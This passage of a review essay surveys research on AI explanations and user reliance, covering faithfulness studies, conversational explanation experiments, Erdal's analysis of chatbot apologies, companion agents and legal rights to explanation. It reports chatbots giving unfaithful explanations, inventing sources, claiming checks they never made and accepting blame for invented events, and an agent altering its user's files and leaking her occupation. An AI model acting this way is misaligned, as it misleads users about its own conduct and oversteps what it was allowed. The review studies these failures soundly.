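### Whether the stated reasons affect the answer

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests faithfulness more generally than by checking whether an explanation mentions a hint. It compares the concepts in a question that most affect the answer with the concepts the explanation mentions. For the loan, a researcher could change the interest rates, the woman's age and her tone one at a time to see which changes altered the recommendation. If her tone mattered most and the explanation mentioned only interest rates, the explanation would be unfaithful. The paper found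 plausible but unfaithful explanations in its tests of three models.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each step in a reasoning trace contributes to the final answer. When the prompt contained a hint, most traces from the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B had no step with a consequential effect, apparently because the hint had already settled the answer.

But traces often do affect the answer. When the reasoning model in this study got a question wrong, it had been locked into the wrong answer from the start in only 12.4 per cent of cases. In 59 per cent, the wrong answer became gradually more likely over the trace. Someone reading such a trace would at least see text that had helped produce the mistake.

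### When a model's account is accurate

Hint tests are designed to catch failures, so they provide little evidence of how informative a typical explanation is. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this by testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer sees the answer and predicts what the model will conclude about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. If the observer's accuracy is *A*₀ without the explanation and *A*₁ with it, the score is

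(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation produces. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. For most of the tasks, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two details. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. They helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

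Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

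The observers were five AI models, so the study shows that the explanations contained useful information, but not that people would notice it or use it correctly.

Models do much worse when they describe their behaviour in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 to predict how often they would do things like give up a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models saw only a description of the situations, there was almost no correlation (0.04) between predicted and actual rates. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but they did just as well (0.28) when asked about capable AI agents in general. They also predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent.

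The two studies differ on whether models have special knowledge of themselves, but they also tested different things. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations of a particular decision on very similar cases, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates of behaviour across many situations. The chatbot's interest calculation may therefore help the woman predict its advice on another loan. She would have much less reason to believe an assurance from the chatbot that it never just tells users what they want to hear.

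### Whether readers notice a false explanation

A reader who sees only the explanation has nothing to compare it with. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters using AI to help with headlines. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the headlines, along with several kinds of explanation. Some prompts asked the model to explain its reasoning, and others asked for a false explanation.

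Participants first rated each response on its own. Their trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between types of response (*p* = 0.60). When they ranked responses side by side, they placed those with deliberately false explanations lower. Chatbot users normally see only one explanation, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that people are poor at catching a misleading explanation in isolation, though they may recognise it when they can compare it with others.

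The ratings may have been too coarse to show differences, since they also failed to distinguish responses with an explanation from those without one, although the rankings did. The researchers also only assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful. Participants could not see how the models had chosen their headlines, so those who ranked the false explanations lower were probably judging how plausible they seemed. A false explanation that fitted its headline well might have been ranked higher.

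### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often overestimate how well they understand things, even when nobody is misleading them. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out step by step how the devices worked. After trying this, people rated their understanding lower than before.

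AI explanations may create a similar illusion, because users can mistake following an explanation for knowing how the system works. A conversation could help by letting them ask about what they don't understand, but it could also strengthen the illusion by giving them a fluent answer to every question.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared conversational explanations with a dashboard. The 306 participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group got no explanations. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as the importance of each detail about the applicant and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. A third group got the same explanations through a chat with fixed options, and a fourth used a version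 of this chat that also commented on the participants' own reasons. A fifth group could type questions to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which selected from the same kinds of explanation and generated text describing the results.

The table gives averages for each group. The second and third columns cover only cases in which the participant and the AI initially disagreed.

| Explanations | Switched to right advice (%) | Kept a right answer against wrong advice (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Time (minutes) |
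|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 57 | 62 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 50 | 29 | 65 | 34 |
| Chat with fixed options | 60 | 23 | 67 | 52 |
| Chat with comments on the user's reasons | 52 | 26 | 64 | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 48 | 11 | 63 | 62 |

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong. The GPT-4 chat had the largest effect, and its users did significantly worse on this measure than dashboard users. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the explanations took considerable time without clearly improving decisions. Each participant saw only three cases in which the AI was wrong, but the differences in overreliance between groups were unlikely to be due to chance.

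The tests do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. Users of the dashboard and of the two simpler chats did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the system, or in how understandable and predictable they rated it. All three groups rated it as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did. Explanations had no significant effect on overall trust in the system or on ratings of its competence.

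He and colleagues also measured understanding more objectively, by comparing the three details that participants considered most important with the three that most influenced the AI's output. Users of the GPT-4 chat did significantly worse than every other group that received explanations. Yet they rated their explanations about as complete, coherent, clear and useful as the other groups did.

This result is consistent with an illusion of explanatory depth, but He and colleagues inferred the illusion rather than measuring it. They could have measured it by asking participants to explain the AI's predictions and then rate their understanding again. Their objective measure is also imperfect. It used the details that participants said had influenced their own decisions, so someone who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with its priorities would have scored badly. The GPT-4 chat was a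 follow-up outside their registered plan, so its results need repeating.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from letting users chat with an assistant instead of giving them a fixed list of questions and answers. They asked 42 people to predict bicycle rentals from details such as the weather and time of day. A model helped, but the researchers had deliberately trained it on too little data, so it made mistakes such as predicting higher demand in strong winds. All participants could see the model's predictions and graphs of how each detail affected the predictions. Some could ask an assistant based on a language model for help reading the graphs, while the others had the fixed list.

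Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback, then made predictions for new cases without feedback or assistance. They were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. Both groups did about equally well:

| Measure | Chat | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error (rentals) | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Questions about how the model works answered correctly (%) | 50 | 47 |
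| Questions about where it goes wrong answered correctly (%) | 34 | 31 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants beat the model even though they correctly answered only about a third of the questions about its errors (guessing would have given 17 per cent). They may have relied more on the feedback and common sense about cycling than on an understanding of the model.

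The results are preliminary because this was a pilot for a larger study. The researchers expect the result to hold with many more participants because the differences were so small, but 42 people are too few to justify that expectation. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the chat could have made predictions anywhere from 10 rentals more accurate to 15 less accurate. Participants also made only modest use of the help, and no group went without help, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind was useful or what would happen if people used the chat more.

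In a chat like this, a language model explains a different model's predictions, and users may not distinguish the two. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, had five people with healthcare backgrounds use both a chat and a dashboard to examine a model that predicts heart disease. The participants found the chat easier to start with, but liked that the dashboard visibly separated the prediction model from the conversation. The researchers designed the chat so that its language model chose which explanation methods to run but never received the results. Fixed templates displayed the results, so the language model could not alter them.

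## Accountability: treating the system as able to answer for itself

When people ask a colleague why she recommended something, they assume that she had a reason and can say what it was. If the advice turns out badly, they may also expect her to help fix the problem. Chatbot users also ask "why?" and almost always get a reply, but it is less clear whether a chatbot can report its reasons, and it usually cannot compensate them for a loss.

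### Garfinkel's trust conditions

Harold Garfinkel argued that conversation depends on assumptions people rarely notice, which he called trust conditions. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) describes four. Each speaker assumes that the other is competent and sincere, that both are trying to understand each other, that the other has reasons for what they say and could give them on request, and that both will help clear up any trouble. This kind of trust does not require a willingness to depend on the other person. A customer can have an orderly conversation with a car dealer without trusting him to sell her a sound car.

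Garfinkel showed how hard people work to maintain these assumptions. In the late 1950s he ran an experiment whose participants believed they were trying out a new kind of psychotherapy. They asked a counsellor yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem through a microphone, and commented on each answer with the microphone off. The answers were random, but participants took them as replies to their questions. They often reported knowing what the counsellor had meant, and when an answer puzzled them, they asked another question to work out what it meant.

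Nobody had a reason for any of the answers, so the participants must have supplied the reasons themselves. Someone who asks whether to change jobs and hears "no" can easily think of a reason for it. Chatbot users don't have to do this, because the chatbot's reply to "why?" already contains reasons.

### The disagreement over ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the program ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s. It is often called the first chatbot, although *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he intended it as a platform for studying conversation between people and machines. ELIZA looked for keywords in what a user typed and inserted them into prepared replies. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. When one user wrote "I am unhappy", it replied, "Do you think coming here will help you not to be unhappy?"

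Some users, including people who knew how ELIZA worked, treated it as if it understood them. This surprised Weizenbaum, who called it "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Garfinkel, who worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, disagreed. He thought users were making sense of ELIZA's replies the way people make sense of anyone's. The therapist script made this easy because people expect a therapist to ask questions and reveal little, so even an evasive reply seemed appropriate.

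If Weizenbaum was right, people who ask a chatbot for its reasons have a false belief about the machine, and learning how it works should stop them. Garfinkel's view implies that they may keep asking even then, because that is how people deal with a puzzling remark.

The evidence here supports Garfinkel. The blog Grand Text Auto (2008) recounts interviews by Sherry Turkle, who found that some ELIZA users tried to keep up the illusion of a real conversation, while others tried to make the program produce as much nonsense as possible. Both groups needed some understanding of how the program worked, and this understanding helped the first group keep talking to it.

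But Garfinkel's account explains only how people find reasons in a machine's replies, and those reasons may be wrong. A participant who stayed in a job because of a random "no" would not have been acting on advice. Weizenbaum's concern about such conversations therefore still holds, even if "delusional" is the wrong word.

ELIZA's users had a good chance of discovering that it could not explain its replies. When they asked it to clear up a confusing one, it could offer only another stock phrase, and after a few attempts they might stop treating it as competent. Garfinkel provoked such breakdowns because they exposed assumptions that usually go unnoticed. A language model, by contrast, can apologise, correct itself and offer a new reason every time a user asks. Pressing it for an explanation may therefore make it seem more competent, whether or not the explanation is true.

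### How users confront a chatbot's mistakes

Erdal's master's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands examines what users do when they notice that a chatbot is wrong. It draws on WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, recorded with users' consent between April 2023 and April 2024. Current systems can usually search the web, which makes some of the mistakes below less likely.

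Erdal excluded short conversations, those not in English, those containing computer code and some others, which left 97,729. He then searched for users' messages with words such as "no" or "wrong", and for pairs of consecutive replies in which the chatbot apologised. This produced 24 conversations in which a user challenged a mistake and remained dissatisfied after the chatbot responded. He analysed six in detail and identified four practices: contradicting the claim, testing the chatbot with a question whose answer the user already knows, proposing a reason for the error, and complaining.

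Users can correct a chatbot without treating it as answerable for its mistakes. One user asked for a paragraph about Nancy B., a Canadian patient who won the right to refuse treatment that was keeping her alive. The chatbot described a 17-year-old whose parents had refused blood transfusions on her behalf. When corrected, it described a dispute between her husband and her parents. The user objected that she had made the decision herself. The chatbot agreed, then said she was in a coma and unable to decide. The user never asked why it kept getting the case wrong, and eventually pasted in 175 words from an authoritative source, which the chatbot paraphrased correctly.

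Another user tested the chatbot after it quoted lines from the ancient Greek writer Pausanias and linked to the passage they supposedly came from. The user could not find the lines there and said so. When the chatbot repeated them, the user asked for the full text of the passage, which was already on the linked page. The chatbot produced a longer version of the invented lines, and the user left without comment.

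A third user complained after the chatbot supplied three links to a page of laptop software and none of them worked. The user wrote, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister." Erdal points out that the user treats the chatbot as a tool and addresses it as a person in the same sentence. He proposes the term "socioinstrument" for a system that users regard as a flawed tool but still expect to account for its flaws.

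The study cannot show how common any of these practices are. Nineteen of the 24 conversations came from the search for repeated apologies, which probably missed users who gave up after one bad answer. Erdal also had no contact with the users, so had to infer what they thought from what they typed.

### The asteroid Perdix

In June 2023 a user asked GPT-4 to describe the asteroid Perdix. The reply was nearly 300 words long and began by giving the asteroid's official number as 11195. The user asked, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" Phrasing the correction as a question was polite and left room for the chatbot to disagree. GPT-4 apologised, confirmed that 8758 was right and added some facts about asteroids, but did not explain where the wrong number came from.

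The user then asked, "why did you say 11195? did you hallucinate?" Hallucination is the usual term for false statements that a language model presents as fact. The chatbot denied hallucinating and blamed "an error in the information provided". The user replied, "i think you may have hallucinated". This time the chatbot said that it could not hallucinate because it had no human sensations, and that the mistake came from an error in processing.

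When the user pointed out that hallucination is a well-known problem with AI, the chatbot correctly explained that the term can refer to an AI system generating incorrect information. It then insisted that its own incorrect information was an error and not a hallucination "in the human sense". Erdal suggests that the chatbot was slow to recognise the technical meaning because its training data ended in 2021, before the term became popular.

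The user then asked the chatbot where it had found the incorrect information. It replied that there was no specific source and that it might have mixed up two pieces of information from its training data. The user dropped the matter and asked for a brief overview of "Perdix (8758)", this time including the number. The chatbot provided the overview, and the conversation ended.

Over four replies, the chatbot blamed the information provided, then its processing, then incorrect information again, and finally a possible mix-up in its training data. The last explanation fits best with how language models work, but it would fit almost any wrong number equally well. Nothing in the conversation shows that the chatbot could find out what caused this error.

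The user apparently knew that such systems make things up, but still asked this one to confirm that it had. Erdal asks whether something known to be unreliable can give a reliable account of its own unreliability. The user seems to have had similar doubts, because they asked for an explanation and then disputed each one they got until the last. Erdal interprets the number in the final request as a sign of reduced trust, although the user may have wanted to be precise.

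### Performative accountability

Erdal uses the term "performative accountability" for replies that look like an account of the chatbot's conduct but do not draw on any memory of why it acted as it did. When a user demands that the chatbot answer for a mistake, the model generates the kind of text that usually follows such a demand. The concept extends an argument by Ole Pütz and Elena Esposito, who found that ChatGPT would "correct" itself whenever a user expressed doubt. It first said that 9791 was not a prime number. When asked if it was sure, it said the number was prime, and when asked again, it went back to its first answer.

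In the conversation about Nancy B., the chatbot apologised for each mistake that the user called incorrect. Later, after the user had supplied the facts, it wrote a new paragraph that wrongly claimed Nancy's parents had disagreed with her decision. This time the user did not point out the error and only asked for a version that didn't mention her family. The chatbot rewrote the paragraph without apologising. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that the apologies depended on how the user responded to a mistake.

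After the complaint about the laptop links, the chatbot replied that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked any link. The user did not respond, so nobody knows whether the explanation was convincing.

The blog AI Weirdness tested such explanations by asking ChatGPT to account for things it had not done. In a new conversation, the blog's author complained that ChatGPT had advised her to plant radishes too late. It apologised, explained that it had given general advice better suited to crops such as tomatoes, and promised to do better. In other conversations it apologised for recommending a giraffe as chief executive and for releasing dinosaurs in Central Park. These absurd accusations may have invited a joking reply, but the radish complaint was ordinary. A plausible explanation from a chatbot is therefore not good evidence that the event it explains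 happened. The blog does not report how often ChatGPT denied such accusations, so the examples show only that it can accept blame for things it did not do.

The Perdix conversation shows a limit to the mirroring. GPT-4 responded to every demand for an explanation but repeatedly rejected the one the user had suggested. A model can answer as if it can explain itself and still disagree with the user about the explanation.

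Erdal goes too far in calling these explanations "inevitably misleading", since Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanation can be informative even without a stored record of its reasons. But their models were not responding to a complaint. When a user demands to know why an answer was wrong, the conversation also contains the correction and often the user's own theory, and the model may build its explanation from these. Nobody seems to have tested whether explanations are as informative then.

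### Systems that keep records

The chatbots Erdal studied had little information beyond their training and the text of the current conversation. Some newer systems also keep memories of past conversations and logs of their actions.

A log can settle some questions that an explanation cannot. If an assistant says that a link worked when it last checked, a record of the pages it opened will show whether it checked. The woman with the loan could also have learned from such a log that the chatbot never looked up her lender's fees, but not why it recommended repaying the loan, because a list of actions does not include the computation that led to them.

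Memories that a model writes for itself are weaker evidence. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined the code of twelve open-source projects for building AI agents, which can use tools and act without waiting for a message. One project, pulse, is a companion, meaning an agent designed to be a friend or partner. It regularly wakes its model when the user is away and lets the model choose an activity. Even when the model chooses to rest, pulse saves a short note that the model can read later. If the user asks what it did that afternoon, the model can consult these notes, but they are only text that a model generated.

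Another project, dylan-heartbeat, lets a model decide whether to message a user who has been silent for a while. If it decides not to, it writes a diary entry. Feng and colleagues found no code that later shows these entries to the model. If the user asks why it didn't message the night before, the model could therefore invent a reason, even though an entry from that night exists.

Systems also differ in what they treat as a fact about the user. The assistant GAIA records only what users say about themselves and excludes its own claims, so that it does not treat its guesses as facts. Miru, a companion, stores the model's impressions, which the user may never have confirmed. A user cannot tell from a reply which kind of record it is based on.

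Feng and colleagues read the code but did not run it, so their findings concern what the systems are set up to do. Even so, the findings show that part of Erdal's argument needs updating. Some systems now have a record of what they did and can give users better-founded answers about it, though they still have no dependable record of why they did it.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. Nine regarded the companion as a romantic partner. They understood the mechanisms they had set up but still attributed decisions to their agents. One woman had programmed hers to wake at set times, and it once looked up a school she had mentioned regretting not attending. She said she had programmed the waking, but that what he did next was "something he decided at that moment". Like the ELIZA users who knew how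 the program worked, she still treated her agent as having reasons.

When agents failed, participants did more than ask for an explanation. One found that her agent had changed files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection, so she restricted it to reading files. Another spent a long time trying to fix an agent that kept choosing the wrong tools, then lost patience, used it less and talked more to a different model. A third stopped using her companion for a time after it no longer behaved like the personality she knew. Some also talked to the agent about the problem. One participant told her agent that she felt hurt when it forgot things, then discussed with it how to change its design.

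Restricting an agent's permissions works whether or not it can explain what went wrong. The agent that could only read files could not damage them again, even if it misunderstood the complaint. An agreement with an agent is less secure, because it lasts only as long as the model keeps to it. One participant relied on an informal agreement after her agent revealed her occupation in a forum post. Feng and colleagues found the same difference in the code they examined. A companion called N.E.K.O has code that stops it from contacting users for a while after they say goodbye, whereas GAIA instructs its model not to repeat offers that users have declined.

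The researchers interviewed ten people from one social media platform and did not verify the participants' descriptions of their systems. The participants are also unusual users, since most people cannot change a chatbot's code. But the interviews show that someone can care about an agent, treat it as answerable and still not rely on what it says.

### Responsibility for what a chatbot says

A chatbot's apology does not oblige anyone to put the mistake right. The chatbot has no money for a refund, and its promise to do better does not normally change what it tells the next user. Users may blame the AI for a bad outcome, but they must claim any compensation from a person or an organisation.

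In an early case, Jake Moffatt consulted a chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022 while booking a flight after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively, but airline staff later told Moffatt that this was not allowed. Moffatt claimed the price difference of 880 Canadian dollars, and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

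Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure for bereavement fares. According to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation*, the tribunal also understood the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The chatbot would then have been responsible for its own mistake, and Moffatt would have had nobody who could pay.

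The tribunal rejected this. It found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and was liable for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

The correct rule was available elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal did not expect customers to check one part of the site against another. Researchers who study reliance would call Moffatt's decision overreliance, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for the result. A customer can therefore be entitled to rely on a chatbot even when relying on it is a mistake.

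*Moffatt* has limited reach. Business Law Today notes that it was not a court decision, and the sum was small. The chatbot was also describing its operator's own rules on the operator's website. The woman with the loan asked a chatbot about a fee set by somebody else, so the case does not settle whether that chatbot's developer would owe her the £200.

People who pass on a chatbot's output may have to answer for it. Erdal describes a report commissioned by the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø to support closing eight schools. The report cited eleven sources that did not exist. Its authors admitted using ChatGPT, and they, not the chatbot, faced media scrutiny and formal investigations.

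### Legal rights to an explanation

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions and requires organisations to provide it. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result (C-203/22).

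A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the outcome would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the firm considered some of the information a trade secret, it would have to submit that information to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see.

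The word "actually" makes this a demand for a faithful explanation as well as an understandable one. A language model's plausible story about a credit score would not meet that demand unless it matched how the firm calculated the score. The firm is also much better placed to explain than the chatbot in the Perdix conversation, because it can examine its own system and test how the result changes.

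The EU AI Act's *Article 86* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. People can request these from an organisation that bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including many that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must also consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the final decision with the help of AI.

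It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the EU AI Act's timetable when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the Act's amended *Article 113*, the first three sections of Chapter III will not apply until 2 December 2027 to the systems that Article 86 covers.

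Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the amendment does not postpone it directly. But the amendment does postpone the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so an organisation could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk systems to explain. Someone seeking an explanation could reply that the Act already lists the systems in question and that lawmakers chose not to delay Article 86.

The ruling and Article 86 both concern decisions that an organisation makes about a person, so neither would help a user who only wants to know why a chatbot gave her certain advice. If a bank in the EU refused the woman a loan because of an automated credit score, she could demand an explanation from those responsible. But if she repays a loan because a chatbot recommended it, that is legally her own decision.

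## How the three judgements combine into reliance

The decision to repay the loan was legally the woman's own, but she may have felt it was partly the chatbot's, which could have led her to check the advice less carefully. She may also have checked less because the explanation made the chatbot seem competent. Yet the explanation also showed her the calculation, which gave her a chance to notice that it left out the lender's fee. A single explanation can therefore make a user more likely to follow bad advice in some ways and less likely in others.

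Matschak and colleagues tried to separate these effects by comparing people's ratings of an AI system's transparency, competence and responsibility with how they used its advice.

### An experiment with car prices

In March 2025, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. For 102 participants, the advice came with SHAP feature attributions for some of the car's details. The other 98 saw only the advice.

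The AI classified 98 per cent of cars correctly in testing, which would have left too few mistakes to study. The researchers therefore altered some of its input data to cause clear errors and set up the tasks so that half the advice was wrong. Participants never found out whether their answers were right. After the last car, they rated statements such as "It was easy for me to see how this AI generates recommendations".

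Matschak and colleagues call a switch from a wrong judgement to right advice a positive consultation, and a switch from a right judgement to wrong advice a negative consultation. Suppose a car is worth $18,000 and a participant correctly puts it above the threshold. If she changes her answer because the AI puts the car below the threshold, that is a negative consultation, or harmful switch. Advice that leaves her answer unchanged counts as neither.

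Participants made an average of 0.6 helpful switches and 1.0 harmful ones over the twelve cars, so the advice left them slightly worse off. Someone who first judges eight of the twelve cars correctly, and then gets advice that is wrong half the time, has about four chances to be led astray and only two to be corrected. The higher number of harmful switches therefore does not mean that wrong advice was more persuasive.

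### Competitive mediation

A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. Perceived transparency might affect switching by raising trust in the AI's competence, by shifting responsibility to the AI, or in some more direct way. Let *a*₁ be the effect of transparency on trust and *b*₁ the effect of trust on switching. Let *a*₂ and *b*₂ be the corresponding effects for responsibility, and *d* the direct effect that remains. Then

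total effect = *d* + *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂.

Mediation is competitive when the direct effect and the mediated effect have opposite signs. The two can cancel out, so an explanation could influence users strongly in opposite ways and still appear to have no effect. The term belongs to a typology credited to Zhao, Lynch and Chen, who complain in *Reconsidering Baron and Kenny* that researchers have abandoned many projects because their data failed an older test for mediation.

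The table fills in the formula with the coefficients that Matschak and colleagues estimated. They appear to be in standard deviations.

| Effect of perceived transparency | On harmful switches | On helpful switches |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 | 0.029 |
| Through competence-based trust | 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 | 0.796 × 0.078 = 0.062 |
| Through responsibility attribution | 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 | 0.664 × 0.125 = 0.083 |
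| Total | 0.173 | 0.174 |

The direct effect of perceived clarity on harmful switches is negative: among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it clearer followed less wrong advice. But people who found the AI clearer usually also trusted it more and gave it more responsibility, and both were associated with more harmful switches. Together, these two indirect effects outweighed the direct one. Overall, a participant who rated the AI one standard deviation clearer than average made about 0.25 more harmful switches over the twelve cars.

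People who found the AI clear followed more of its right advice and more of its wrong advice. The total effects on helpful and harmful switches are almost identical, and both are statistically significant. Matschak and colleagues see a paradox because the mediated effects were significant only for harmful switches. But helpful switches were rarer, which made the mediated effects on them harder to detect, and the researchers report no test of whether these effects differ between the two outcomes.

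The protective direct effect is the least secure part of the result. Before adjustment, perceived transparency had a small positive correlation with harmful switches (0.139). The relationship becomes negative only after the model adjusts for trust and responsibility, and it is then only just significant (*p* = 0.045). A second analysis, better suited to count data, gave a similar estimate with somewhat stronger evidence (*p* = 0.014). But perceived transparency and trust were strongly correlated (0.774), which means few participants can have found the AI clear without trusting it, and the estimate depends heavily on those few.

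### What the experiment can show about causes

Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations, so the explanations' effects are the experiment's best evidence about causes. Most of these effects were small. Receiving explanations correlated at 0.230 with perceived transparency, but only at 0.097 with trust, 0.100 with responsibility attribution, 0.105 with harmful switches and 0.039 with helpful ones. With 200 participants, a correlation below about 0.14 is not statistically significant.

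The experiment shows that explanations made the AI seem clearer, and that people who found it clearer followed more wrong advice. It does not establish that explanations led people to follow wrong advice. Based on the published figures, people with explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches each than people without them, but a rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere between 0.1 fewer and 0.7 more.

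Those people may have differed in other ways. Someone who generally trusts technology may rate an AI as clear and competent and follow its advice whatever the explanation says. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, participants' general tendency to trust such systems was significantly related to every rating of understanding and trust.

Another problem is that participants rated the AI after they had made all their decisions. A person who has changed several answers on the AI's advice has a motive to think it competent. One of the statements about responsibility was "I feel that this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation", which is true of someone who followed the AI's estimates. The responsibility scale may therefore partly measure reliance itself, which could explain why it correlated more strongly with harmful switches (0.316) than trust did (0.263).

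Matschak and colleagues compared their model with two alternatives that differed only in how trust and responsibility affect each other. Neither included an effect of switching on the ratings.

A stronger test would change the mediators directly. The researchers suggest that designers could remind users that "Final decision authority remains with you". An experiment could show this reminder to a random half of participants while giving everyone the same advice and explanations. If those who saw it made fewer harmful switches, that would strengthen the evidence that responsibility helps explain them. Telling some participants beforehand that the AI had a poor record would similarly test the role of trust.

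### Pooled evidence on trust

The weak link between explanations and trust in the car experiment is in line with the correlation of about 0.2 that Atf and Lewis found across 90 studies. They report 0.196 in their table of results (95 per cent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), but also give 0.194 in their text. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

The narrow interval describes the average, and individual studies varied much more. Atf and Lewis attribute 78 per cent of the variation in results to real differences between studies rather than chance. Their estimate of how much the true correlation varies implies a range from roughly zero to almost 0.4, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

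It is also unclear what the average measures. In the car experiment, trust correlated at 0.097 with receiving an explanation and at 0.774 with finding the AI clear. Either could count as a correlation between explainability and trust, but only the first shows what happens when a designer adds an explanation. Atf and Lewis give a single figure for all 90 studies. Thirty of these measured trust with methods such as interviews and observation, and the paper does not explain how these methods produced correlations comparable with those from questionnaires.

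### Pooled evidence on performance

A small increase in trust would be worth having if people also made better decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 articles to test whether they do. All the studies used classification tasks, in which participants choose between fixed answers, and measured how many decisions were correct. The table gives the differences in accuracy, measured in standard deviations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the main results.

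| Comparison | Difference in performance |
|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, compared with no help | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI advice with explanations, compared with advice alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Same comparison, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Same comparison, studies with some concerns | 0.11 |
| Same comparison, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 |
| Same comparison, without the high-risk studies | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) |

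AI advice with explanations helped people considerably, but the explanations added little beyond the advice itself. In a study by He and colleagues, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. In a similar experiment, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would mean about one extra correct decision in a hundred.

Even that may overstate the benefit of explanations. The apparent benefit was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, and studies at low risk showed no significant benefit. Common problems included not describing how researchers assigned people to groups and excluding participants after the experiment had begun. Only four studies were at high risk, so the figure of 0.28 is uncertain. Without those four, however, the overall benefit was no longer statistically significant.

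The type of explanation made no detectable difference to performance. Feature attributions, as in the car experiment, improved performance by 0.11 standard deviations over advice alone, and similar examples improved it by 0.07. Describing what would change the prediction had an effect of −0.02. Haag suggests that an explanation's usefulness may depend more on how well it suits the task than on its general type.

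### Following more advice without judging it better

Even this small average benefit may come from people following more advice, most of it right, rather than from recognising mistakes. Haag could not check whether the AI's accuracy explained differences between studies, because too few studies reported accuracy or it varied too little.

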